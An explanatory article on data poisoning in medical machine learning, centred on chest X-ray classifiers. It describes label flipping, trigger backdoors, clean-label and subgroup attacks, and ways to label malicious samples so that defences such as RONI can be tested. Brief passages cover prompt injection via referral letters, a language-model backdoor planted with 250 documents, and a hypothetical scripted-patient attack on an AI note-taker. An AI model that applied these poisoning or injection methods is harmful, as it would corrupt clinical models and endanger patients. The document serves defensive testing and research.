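# Labelling malicious training data in medical machine learning and using it to test defences

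## How training data can be used to attack a medical model

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Medical models are exposed to it in many ways because they learn from scans, health records and text that many people can alter before training. Security researchers have developed many defences, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) categorises more than 70 of them for image models alone. To find out whether a defence works, a hospital or manufacturer has to run it on data in which the malicious items are already known. Such items are hard to obtain and label, and the test result depends heavily on how the tester obtains and labels them.

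### Training and testing a chest X-ray classifier

To build a model that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal", developers start with a collection of past X-rays, each with a label, the finding a radiologist recorded for it. An X-ray with its label is called a training item, or sample. During training, a program predicts the label for each item, compares its prediction with the actual label and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection several times, and each pass is called an epoch. The model learns whatever patterns connect the images with the labels, including ones no radiologist would recognise as medical, because nobody gives it a rule for what pneumonia looks like.

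The developers also set some X-rays aside as a test set and measure how often the finished model classifies them correctly. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security point out in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that this score is reliable only if the test set is independent of the training set. If the score is high enough, the developers assume the model will do about as well on new patients and deploy it.

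This routine is open to attack at several points. Many organisations take data from outside because they cannot afford to collect and label it under controlled conditions. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe three common arrangements: a developer may train a model from scratch on outside data, fine-tune somebody else's model (train it a little further on a smaller collection), or hand all the training to another company. Hospital staff with routine access to the data could also interfere with it. The check at the end covers only the kinds of image in the test set.

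### Poisoning, evasion and hidden instructions

The most widely used vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on training from attacks on a model already in use. In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data. In the earliest known example, from 2006, researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Work on spam filters followed in 2008.

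In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and alters an input to the finished model so that the model misreads it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gives the example of an altered scan that gets past an automated screening flag, and mentions earlier work in which the changes were too small for a clinician to notice. The model still reads the next patient's unaltered scan as usual. Poisoning, by contrast, creates a fault in the model itself, so every hospital that installs the model also gets the fault.

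Chatbots and other language models can also be attacked by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a referral letter. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, an account of a radiology congress session, explains that this works because a language model receives instructions and data mixed together in ordinary language. The article contrasts prompt injection with poisoning, which works more slowly, and cites researchers who hid false medical text in a large open training dataset. Cleaning the training data does not prevent evasion or prompt injection, so a tester must first decide which kind of attack the defence should stop.

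### The kinds of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning mainly by what the attacker hopes to achieve.

An availability attack makes a model perform so badly overall that people can no longer use it. For example, if someone swaps the labels "pneumonia" and "normal" on a large share of the training X-rays, the classifier begins to miss disease and raise false alarms across all patients. This method, called label flipping, changes only the recorded labels. It is crude and may need a large percentage of poisoned items to do this much damage. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues call availability attacks "indiscriminate poisoning".

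A targeted attack causes a model to make errors on particular cases or groups of patients but not on others. For example, a classifier might miss pneumonia in women over 70 but read everyone else's X-rays correctly. Some targeted attacks affect only a few test images that the attacker chose in advance, while subpopulation attacks affect everyone who shares certain features.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model err when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present in the input. An attacker could add a small bright square to the corner of some training X-rays and label them all "normal". The trained model would then report any X-ray with that square as normal, whatever the lungs look like. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only class in the literature that requires control of test inputs as well as training data. Getting the square onto a patient's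 image would be difficult in a clinic, but some triggers can be introduced without editing a file. Researchers attacking face recognition, for example, have used sunglasses and earrings.

Any of these aims may be combined with clean-label poisoning, in which each item still carries a label that looks correct to a human. For example, an attacker might make faint changes to X-rays that show pneumonia and are labelled "pneumonia", and a radiologist reviewing them would find nothing to correct. NIST defines clean-label poisoning by the attacker's lack of control over labels, while Cinà and colleagues refer to items whose content seems to fit their labels. The difference matters to a tester because a reviewer can check whether a label is plausible, whereas the attacker's lack of control over labels is a claim about access. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned items but rest on more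 realistic assumptions.

The NIST taxonomy has a fourth class, model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. It arises mostly in federated learning, where hospitals keep their data and share only model updates.

The boundaries between these classes are not fully settled. Berghoff and colleagues count an attack that lowers accuracy only on stop signs as an attack on availability, but it fits better under targeted poisoning in the NIST scheme. A test report should therefore include both the class name and a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

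### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Researchers describe a backdoor experiment with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training items that are poisoned. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test cases. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack produces the intended error. For a backdoor, these test inputs all contain the trigger.

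Suppose a developer trains the pneumonia classifier twice on 10,000 X-rays, once on sound data and once after an attacker has poisoned 250 of them with the bright square, a poisoning rate of 2.5%. The test set contains 500 X-rays with pneumonia and 500 without. All the figures below are invented.

| | Trained on sound data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test X-rays classified correctly (clean accuracy) | 920 of 1,000 (92.0%) | 917 of 1,000 (91.7%) |
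| Pneumonia X-rays without the square, reported as normal | 40 of 500 (8.0%) | 42 of 500 (8.4%) |
| The same pneumonia X-rays with the square, reported as normal | 41 of 500 (8.2%) | 475 of 500 (95.0%) |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would see a difference of three images in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The attack success rate is 95%. The sound model also misses some pneumonia, with or without the square, so about 40 of the 475 misses would have happened without the attack. The calculation leaves out the 500 normal X-rays because "normal" is the correct report for them. Counting them as successes would credit the attack with answers the model would have given anyway.

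The backdoor goes unnoticed because ordinary images almost never contain the trigger, as Berghoff and colleagues explain. An availability attack lowers the test score, so it usually becomes apparent before deployment. But developers often split a single collection into training and test sets. If somebody flipped labels in the collection before the split, some of the test labels are wrong too, and the score is unreliable.

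Researchers now commonly report a model's accuracy both on the attacker's task and on clean data. A defence that lowered the first without largely preserving the second would be of little use to a clinic. *BAPLe++* (2026), for example, covers backdoors in four medical foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) across six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue images. Its defence lowered accuracy on the attacker's task more consistently than simple transformations of the input did, and largely preserved clean accuracy.

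The number of poisoned items an attacker needs is disputed. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 are often enough, typically with success rates of 60% or more, and that the absolute number matters rather than the poisoning rate. In its example, 250 poisoned images are enough in a training set of a million (0.025%). The paper argues that 250 items over three to five epochs give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the hidden rule, however much clean data surrounds them. That argument is incomplete because exposures to clean data grow with the dataset. A more convincing reason may be that clean images lack the trigger and so contain little that would contradict the rule. The underlying results also come from laboratory experiments, many of them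 on general image collections with no medical content. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports a similar figure for language models, from a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 tampered documents opened a backdoor. Until the question is settled for medical data, test reports should give both the number of poisoned items and the rate.

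### What a defence can do

A defender can act before, during or after training.

The defender can filter the data before training, a step the security literature calls sanitization. Most filters look for items that differ from the rest, either in the data themselves or in the internal responses they produce in a model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filtering works better when a relatively large share of the data is poisoned and less well against stealthy attacks. An attacker must therefore balance the attack's success against the risk of detection. In medicine, an X-ray of a rare disease also differs from the rest, so a strict filter may discard the images most needed to train the model.

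The defender can also leave the bad items in and train in a way that tolerates them. One method is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine their predictions by vote, so that a few poisoned items can affect only a few votes. Another is to ignore the items with the largest errors during training. Some methods add random noise to reduce the effect of flipped labels.

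After training, the defender can inspect the model and repair it. One way to inspect it is to search for a small pattern that pushes almost any image towards the same answer, which would suggest a trigger. These searches generally assume that the trigger has a fixed form and place, but newer attacks use triggers that change from image to image. To repair the model, the defender can remove parts of the network or train it again, often on a trusted set, which is a small collection of data that the defender has checked and assumes to be sound.

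All of these methods need assumptions about the attack to work. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without them, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In radiology, for example, if one hospital prints its own marker on every film and treats mostly severe cases, a model may learn to associate the marker with disease even though nobody intended any harm.

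Conventional security measures are still useful alongside these methods. Cinà and colleagues recommend restricting who may change or approve training data, monitoring the system, and keeping audit trails. Audit trails support provenance, the record of where a data item came from and what was done to it.

### Known malicious samples and the lack of real ones

In the earlier example, 250 of the 10,000 X-rays carry the bright square. Suppose a filter removes 300 X-rays. It may have caught 240 poisoned images and discarded 60 sound ones, or it may have discarded 300 sound images and caught no poisoned ones. To tell which happened, the tester needs a ground-truth mask, a list of which items were poisoned, and must keep it hidden from the defence until scoring. To measure an attack success rate, the tester also needs to know the trigger so they can add it to the test images.

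There appear to be no samples recovered from real attacks on hospitals, which would be the obvious material for testing defences. As of early December 2026, no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a clinical model was publicly known. Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight attack scenarios for health care, which they describe as "not documented incidents". In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said the aim was to strengthen safeguards before real incidents occur. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists four prominent "real-world" cases, and the only medical one is a 2018 research study on a model for the blood thinner warfarin.

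Attacks have been confirmed outside medicine. Vassilev and colleagues report that users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016, and they also list large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter and a campaign against the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. A hospital model that its developers train once on a closed archive is harder to reach, which may partly explain why no attacks have been confirmed in medicine.

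However, the record is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary patients, and errors confined to one group could be mistaken for an existing health disparity. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, but this is expert judgement and nobody has measured it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites November 2025 guidance from a coalition of more than 400 health care organisations, which lists model poisoning among the threats that call for dedicated incident response.

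Researchers therefore nearly always make the malicious samples themselves. They take a clean medical dataset, poison a chosen number of items and record which ones. This gives them an exact ground-truth mask and lets them repeat the test at several poisoning rates. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* uses three. It also means that whoever runs the test usually decides what counts as malicious.

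## Deciding which data count as malicious

A simple working rule for testers is that training data are malicious when they are likely to disrupt normal learning or compromise integrity. This rule is easy to apply to 250 X-rays that carry a bright square and a false label, but much harder to apply to one mislabelled X-ray in a hospital archive, because the answer depends on what "likely" and "integrity" mean.

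### When data are likely to do harm

The same data can harm one model more than another. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, flipped pneumonia labels for chosen groups of patients and trained three kinds of neural network on the altered data. Female patients were more vulnerable to missed diagnoses than male patients with one network, but less vulnerable with the other two.

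The harm an example does also depends on the rest of the training set. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a trigger in 5% of a collection of small photographs. The model classified only about 13% of pictures with the trigger correctly, so the attack worked. But when the researchers trained models on random halves of the collection, adding or removing one poisoned picture made no difference, because the models had already learned the backdoor from the others. A tester who measured each picture's effect separately would therefore have judged them all harmless.

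Abtahi and colleagues argue that the amount of clean data may matter less for backdoors than one would expect. It probably matters more for label flipping without a trigger, because correctly labelled images of similar patients contradict the false labels.

A poisoned dataset may contain no malicious items. *AI Product Security*, a 2023 primer for developers, counts deleting and reordering data as poisoning, as well as adding and changing them, and notes that too many examples of one class can also distort what a model learns. If someone deletes half the X-rays of children with pneumonia from an archive, every remaining image can still be genuine and correctly labelled. The tester therefore has to judge whether a group of items or a change to the dataset is harmful, and specify the model, training set and kind of error to which that judgement applies.

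Read literally, the "disrupt normal learning" half of the rule would exclude backdoors, because a backdoored model learns in the normal way from the data it receives and its accuracy on clean data barely changes. The rule would then cover backdoors only through the word "integrity".

### Two meanings of integrity

In information security, NIST's glossary defines *data integrity* as the property that data have not been altered in an unauthorised manner. The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, defines integrity in nearly the same words but adds unauthorised destruction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

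In machine learning security, "integrity" often describes the behaviour of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. Berghoff and colleagues instead define integrity as a guarantee that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. This definition combines several distinct properties, since an archive can be complete and free of tampering but still contain wrong diagnoses.

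Health care has a third usage. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare*, a 2020 survey, defines an integrity attack as one that raises false negatives and an availability attack as one that raises false positives. By that definition, changing "pneumonia" to "normal" for one group of patients is an integrity attack and the opposite change is an availability attack, even though both need the same access and method.

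The difference between changed data and a misbehaving model is the important one for a tester, since either can occur without the other.

| | Nobody changed the data without authority | Somebody changed the data without authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning is not harmed** | A radiologist reads an X-ray correctly and the archive keeps the label. | A clerk without editing rights corrects a typing error that had turned "pneumonia" into "normal". |
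| **Learning is harmed** | Doctors at a clinic have long missed pneumonia in one group of patients, and the archive holds exactly what they wrote. | An outsider changes "pneumonia" to "normal" on the X-rays of women over 70. |

The working rule labels other cases malicious along with the outsider's attack, whichever meaning of integrity it uses. If integrity means that nobody changed the data without authority, the rule covers every case except the correctly read X-ray, including the clerk's helpful correction. If it means that the model behaves correctly, the rule covers the missed diagnoses as well as the attack.

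### Four criteria and the evidence they need

A tester can instead judge data by intent, origin, effect or content.

A definition based on intent counts data as malicious if someone supplied or changed them to make a model err. This is closest to the everyday meaning, and Vassilev and colleagues define both availability and integrity attacks as deliberate interference. Evidence of intent is mostly found outside the dataset, in access logs, messages or an admission. In an experiment, the tester knows the intent because they made the changes themselves. This definition wrongly includes failed attacks, such as a trigger too faint for the model to learn, so a defence would lose marks for leaving harmless images in place. It also misses unplanned harm. Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, give the example of studies that search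 the whole genome for variants linked to disease but under-represent people of non-European ancestry, which arguably poisons the resulting models against them.

Origin concerns where the data came from and whether the people who handled them were authorised to do so. The evidence is provenance, including access records and cryptographic signatures that reveal later changes. Much of this checking can be automated, but judging data by origin wrongly labels sound X-rays from a clinic with poor records as malicious, along with the clerk's correction. It also misses attacks by authorised people and data that were false from the start. Berghoff and colleagues warn that even a dataset from a trusted source may have been attacked before the source passed it on.

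An interview published by Karolinska Institutet describes a hypothetical attack that Abtahi and colleagues call a "medical scribe Sybil attack". Coordinated visitors attend many ordinary-looking appointments and recite scripted medical histories, which an AI note-taker transcribes. The clinic creates the records through its normal workflow and nobody alters them afterwards, so a provenance check would find nothing wrong. *AI Product Security* recommends investigating when outliers keep coming from a small subset of contributors. That might expose the visitors, but it would also flag a small children's hospital in a network of adult hospitals.

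Under the effect criterion, data count as malicious if they make the trained model worse, which testers usually check by training the model with and without them. This criterion is the closest to what matters for patients, but it wrongly includes honest mistakes and biased records, which can do as much damage as an attack. It also misses harm that the tester did not think to measure. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone tests the model with the trigger, and an attack on a small group of patients barely changes the overall score.

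A clinician would naturally examine the content of the data, such as whether the label fits the scan or whether a recorded dose is possible. The evidence is an expert reading, preferably supported by something the first reader did not have, such as a later CT scan. This criterion will make honest errors and unusual patients look suspicious, and it will miss clean-label poisoning. An expert who reviews items one by one will also miss a collection in which every item is correct but the proportions are misleading.

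Some researchers combine the criteria. The benchmark in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, an October 2026 paper, contains misleading medical evidence and reasoning that the researchers deliberately generated. They filtered this material with automated judges, compared its effect on undefended systems with that of matched clean material, and had human medical reviewers validate it independently. The benchmark covers material that a system consults while answering rather than training data, but the same checks would suit a set of poisoned training items.

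### Mistakes, rare diseases and altered images

An honest misdiagnosis makes a label wrong, but neither its intent nor its origin is malicious. Its effect depends on how many similar mistakes the dataset contains. Berghoff and colleagues report that unintended wrong labels can make up as much as 30% of a dataset, so a tester who called every wrong label malicious could wrongly conclude that an ordinary archive was full of attacks. The image and label might be identical whether a radiologist missed the pneumonia or an attacker changed the label afterwards. Distinguishing the two requires information from outside the file, such as the original report or the edit history.

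A correctly labelled X-ray of a rare disease is not malicious under any of the four criteria, but it can easily look malicious. It differs from most of the collection, and a reviewer who has never seen the disease may think the label is wrong. It may also have a large effect on the model, because there are few other images of the disease to learn from. That effect is beneficial, so a tester has to record whether an influential item makes the model better or worse for the patients concerned.

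The narrower definition of integrity does not cover a fabricated public dataset. Someone who invents 5,000 patient records and posts them as the archive of a real hospital has altered no existing record. A broader definition in US federal law, which NIST also lists, includes the authenticity of information and would cover the false claim about the source. Openly labelled synthetic records make no such claim, and developers often use them to enlarge a training set.

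Intent is harder to establish, because someone might invent records for a teaching exercise and a stranger might later repost them as real. Deliberate poisoning is still a credible threat. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* describes an attacker who hides a trigger in health records, changes the recorded outcome (for example, from death to survival), and distributes the result as public data. The trigger is a pattern of missing values, which a reviewer would have little reason to notice because real health records often have missing values.

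Images that their owner has altered to prevent unauthorised training are also hard to classify as malicious or not. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes several tools for protecting personal photographs from face recognition. Fawkes changes a photograph so that a classifier cannot match it to unaltered pictures of the same person, although later work found it ineffective against real-world systems. LowKey evaded commercial systems. A related method alters every image in a dataset so that models trained on it perform badly.

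A hospital could do the same to the teaching images on its website to disrupt learning, and if the method worked, the model would perform worse. But the hospital has every right to alter its own images, and many people would sympathise with its reasons. The images present much the same technical problem as an attack for someone testing a filter, but they are not evidence of a security breach.

### Flipped labels for one group of patients

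Doctors may miss a disease more often in one group of patients than in others, and a model trained on their records can learn to do the same. Among the cases that are hard to label, this kind of under-diagnosis has the most direct experimental evidence. Kulkarni and colleagues deliberately produced it to see whether anyone would notice.

They used 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from a pneumonia detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They grouped the patients by sex, by five age bands and by every combination of the two, which gave 17 groups. They then attacked one group at a time by relabelling a random share of its pneumonia cases as "no finding". The share was 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They changed labels in the training data and in the validation data used to monitor training, but not in the test data.

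The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model reports as clear. If FN is the number of missed cases and TP the number of cases found, this is FN / (FN + TP). The team also measured the false omission rate, the share of "clear" reports that are wrong. This is FN / (FN + TN), where TN is the number of healthy patients reported as clear.

To compare groups, they took the difference between the group's error rate and the overall rate, and fitted a logistic curve to show how it changed as they flipped more labels:

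difference = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr))

Here r is the share of labels flipped, α sets the starting point and ν (nu) sets the slope, which the researchers call the group's vulnerability. A positive ν means the group falls behind the overall model as the flips increase. It is not a percentage and has no direct clinical meaning. The values below are for false negatives, and each row shows the effect on the group the researchers attacked. They tested the same models on CheXpert and MIMIC, two outside collections of X-rays.

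| Attacked group | RSNA test set | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Male | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Aged 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Aged 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Aged 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Aged 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The attacks mostly harmed the intended group, and most of the harm carried over to the outside collections. The youngest group is the exception because neither outside collection includes children. The researchers left patients over 80 out of their main results because there were too few.

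Results for the youngest patients also show how such an attack can stay hidden. About 6% of the training images came from this group, and only those with pneumonia could have their labels flipped, so the poisoning rate was below 6%. With 75% of those labels flipped, the model missed significantly more pneumonia in this group than with none flipped. Its overall performance did not change significantly, and neither did the group's AUROC, a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

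Comparing groups would not have settled the question either. With half the labels flipped, the model's false negative rate was 4 percentage points lower for the youngest patients than for patients overall. With 75% flipped, it was 5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that a careful attacker could flip just enough labels to reduce the model's performance on a group from above average to average.

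The word "undetectable" in the paper's subtitle is therefore too strong. A hospital could notice the rise in the group's false negative rate if it knew the rate before the attack and had enough patients and reliable test labels. Many hospitals would have neither a clean baseline nor an independently labelled test set.

Attacks on one group sometimes harmed another. When the researchers flipped labels for female patients under 20, the false negative rate rose for male patients in the same age group (ν = 1.99) and hardly changed for the female patients (−0.18). The test set had only 137 images of these female patients, so this result may be partly chance, but it is still a reason to check neighbouring groups as well as the one whose labels look wrong.

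The researchers also attacked only one group at a time and tested no defences. Whether small groups were more vulnerable depended on how the researchers measured vulnerability. Two alternative measures were strongly linked to group size, but the one they adopted was not significantly linked to it. Real under-diagnosis is unlikely to be random, since doctors presumably miss faint pneumonia more often than obvious pneumonia, and a model might learn something different from that pattern.

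Deliberately flipped labels and biased diagnoses can produce the same kind of wrong label and harm the same patients. Kulkarni and colleagues note that ordinary labelling errors, including those from clinical bias, could make label-flipping attacks hard to detect. A tester can measure the harm to a patient group without knowing the cause, but needs evidence from outside the dataset before calling it an attack.

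### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Scanner marks raise the same problem for backdoors. As with the hospital marker described earlier, a model may learn to treat a scanner's mark as a sign of disease even though nobody acted maliciously. It will then make mistakes at a hospital where the mark is unrelated to disease. Anyone who knew about the link could also cause a false alarm by adding the mark to a healthy patient's X-ray.

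Khaddaj and colleagues argue that data alone cannot separate a case like this from a planted backdoor. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. A successful backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present, and leaves its behaviour on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.
2. Natural features can work in the same way. In ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a tennis ball in a picture pushes models towards the answer "tennis ball" even when the picture is mainly of something else. In another collection, adding antlers to a picture makes models more likely to answer "deer".
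3. An attacker can use a natural-looking feature as the trigger. The researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Models trained on these pictures then tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.
4. Methods that look for outliers need to know what normal data look like. Statisticians can prove that such methods work if they assume, for example, that the data roughly follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

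A detector that uses only the dataset has no general way to distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. If two archives are identical, but a scanner printed the marks in one and an attacker added them to the other, any such detector must return the same result for both.

Detection can still work under this argument, but every detector relies on an assumption about the data or the attack and will fail when that assumption is false. The argument also applies only to what can be learned from the data themselves, so a maintenance record showing that the scanner printed the mark would settle the question.

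Khaddaj and colleagues find a weakness in the assumptions behind each type of existing defence. Some defences assume that poisoned items form a separate cluster inside the model, but an attacker who knows the defence can avoid this. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular form, but an attacker can use a hat as the trigger. A third group assumes that poisoned items do not help the model with clean ones, but clean-label items can. The last group assumes that every feature the model needs appears in more items than an attacker could poison. Rare diseases are a problem for this assumption, because a hospital may have only a few dozen examples of one.

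The researchers propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as anything that is either present in an input or absent from it, such as a hat or a bright square. To measure its strength, they train models on many random subsets of the data and see how the results change with the number of items that have the feature. Let g(k) be the average model output on items with the feature when k other such items are in the training set. A higher output means that the model favours the item's recorded label more strongly. The strength of the feature at k is the gain from one more item:

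s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The following invented example uses the bright square. For simplicity, g(k) here is the percentage of X-rays with the square that the model classifies as "normal".

| Poisoned X-rays in training | Reported as "normal" | Average gain per added X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | – |
| 50 | 40% | 0.64 points |
| 100 | 90% | 1.00 point |
| 250 | 95% | 0.03 points |

The square is a strong feature while the model is still learning the backdoor. After that, extra examples add almost nothing.

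The assumption itself compares features that appear in the same number of items, p. If each training run uses a share α of the data, a typical run contains about αp items with the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, at this point, the trigger is stronger than every other such feature by at least some positive margin δ:

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

They justify this by noting that, for a backdoor to succeed, the output must be low with no poisoned items and high with all of them, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

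The defence can fail because the steep rise need not occur at αp. This happened with the photographs in which 5% carried a trigger. Random halves of the collection already contained so many poisoned pictures that the strength was close to zero. The researchers checked the assumption by measuring how well estimated strength separated poisoned pictures from clean ones, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The score was 60.9 for this attack and between 97.0 and 99.9 for the other seven they tried. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the score for this attack rose to 99.3.

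Those checks used the true list of poisoned pictures. When the algorithm had to find them itself, the scores ranged from 74.4 to 95.5, which was still good enough for a useful defence. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring pictures and retrained, accuracy on pictures with the trigger returned to between 83% and 85% in all eight cases. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

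A hospital would have reason to hesitate before copying the method. The researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, all on everyday photographs. They also usually removed 10% of the training set, even when only 1.5% was poisoned, so at least 85% of the pictures discarded in those cases were unpoisoned. In a medical archive, some of those could be the only examples of a rare disease. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each new picture quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. A rare disease with a distinctive appearance could be a strong feature for the same reason, and a tester relying on the assumption would have no way to know that the feature is harmless.

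### A rule with three labels

Much of the difficulty comes from asking one word to describe damage, interference and purpose all at once. A tester can avoid this by recording the three separately. The following rule is short enough to include in a test plan:

Each item, group of items or change to the dataset is marked "yes", "no" or "unknown" under three labels, with the evidence noted for each. It is **harmful** if a specified model makes more errors of a specified kind, on specified patients or inputs, with the data as they are than with the data left out or corrected, and the increase exceeds a margin set before the test. It is **tampered with** if someone added, changed or removed data without authority, or gave the data a false origin. It is **deliberate** if someone added, changed or removed data in order to make a model err or perform worse. An item counts as a malicious sample if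 it is deliberate and belongs to a group or change that is harmful.

Judging harm by the group ensures that poisoned items are still labelled malicious when removing any one of them would not reduce the harm. The definition of a malicious sample does not require tampering, because the scripted visits to a clinic could be an attack even though no data are altered. If a deliberate attack fails to harm the model, the tester can report its items separately as a failed attack.

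The labels for the difficult cases would look like this:

| Case | Harmful | Tampered with | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single honest misdiagnosis | Usually no | No | No |
| A correctly labelled rare disease | No | No | No |
| A scanner mark linked to a diagnosis | Yes, where the link does not hold | No | No |
| Under-diagnosis recorded for one group | Yes, if the model repeats it | No | Unknown without further evidence |
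| Invented records posted as a real archive | Unknown until tested | Yes | Unknown without evidence of purpose |
| Images altered by their owner to block training | Yes, if the method works | No | Yes |
| Scripted visits to a clinic | Unknown until tested | No | Yes |
| An outsider's label flips against one group | Yes, if enough labels change | Yes | Yes |

Under this rule, the owner's altered images count as malicious samples if they work. This is reasonable when testing a filter, as long as the report also states that nobody tampered with the images. A tester who thinks the label is unfair can exclude protective alterations, but should record this before the test begins.

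The original working rule can still serve as a screen. A hospital has good reason to set aside and investigate data that appear harmful or show signs of tampering, whatever the cause. It should mark "deliberate" as unknown until there is evidence of purpose, since harm alone cannot establish intent. In an experiment, the tester can usually fill in that label immediately because they made the changes on purpose.

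Separate labels also make test results easier to interpret. Suppose a filter removes 300 X-rays, of which 240 carry a planted trigger. With a single label, the other 60 all count as false alarms. With three labels, the tester might find that 45 of them were honest misdiagnoses that had been making the model worse, and that 15 were correctly labelled images of a rare disease. Removing the 45 helps the model, but losing the 15 could harm patients.

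## Measuring whether suspect data harm the model

A tester can find out whether suspect data are harmful by training a model with and without them and comparing the results. This is difficult because training is slow, one item rarely changes the results much, and the comparison needs test data that the tester can trust.

### Reject On Negative Impact

The best-known version of this procedure comes from spam filtering. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of a filter's training messages could make it useless. In their "dictionary attack", spam messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. A later version added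 a calibrated threshold. Applied to X-rays, it would work as follows:

1. Draw several pairs of image sets from a trusted set, each pair consisting of a small training set and a separate quiz set.
2. For each pair, train one model on the training set alone and another on the training set plus the candidate X-ray.
3. Score both models on the quiz set and average the change in accuracy over all the pairs.
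4. Repeat this with X-rays known to be sound, to learn how much accuracy normally varies.
5. Reject the candidate if its average change is far below the normal range.

Let A(T, Q) be the accuracy on quiz set Q of a model trained on T. With m pairs, the impact of item z is

impact(z) = (1/m) × Σ [A(Tᵢ + z, Qᵢ) − A(Tᵢ, Qᵢ)]

If M is the median impact of the sound items and S is their standard deviation, the calibrated version rejects z when

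impact(z) < M − 3S

The following invented example has five pairs, and each quiz set has 100 X-rays. The sound items have a median impact of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the threshold is −1.5 percentage points.

| Candidate X-ray | Change in number correct, by pair | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct label | 0, +1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.0 | Keep |
| Pneumonia relabelled "normal" | −2, −3, −1, −2, −2 | −2.0 | Reject |
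| Rare disease, correct label | −1, −2, −2, −1, −2 | −1.6 | Reject |
| Bright square, false label | −1, 0, 0, +1, −1 | −0.2 | Keep |

The test catches the flipped label, but it also discards a sound image of a rare disease and lets a backdoor image through.

Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages, small enough for a single message to make a visible difference, and quiz sets of 50. RONI caught every dictionary message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each dictionary message caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The gap between harmful and harmless items is likely to be smaller in a hospital's data, because a mislabelled X-ray affects a much smaller share of predictions than a dictionary message, which changes how the filter treats almost every email.

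The method also requires a lot of computation. Testing 10,000 X-rays with five pairs would take 50,000 training runs, plus a few hundred for the baseline and calibration. In the calibrated spam experiments, training took about a hundred times as long as usual.

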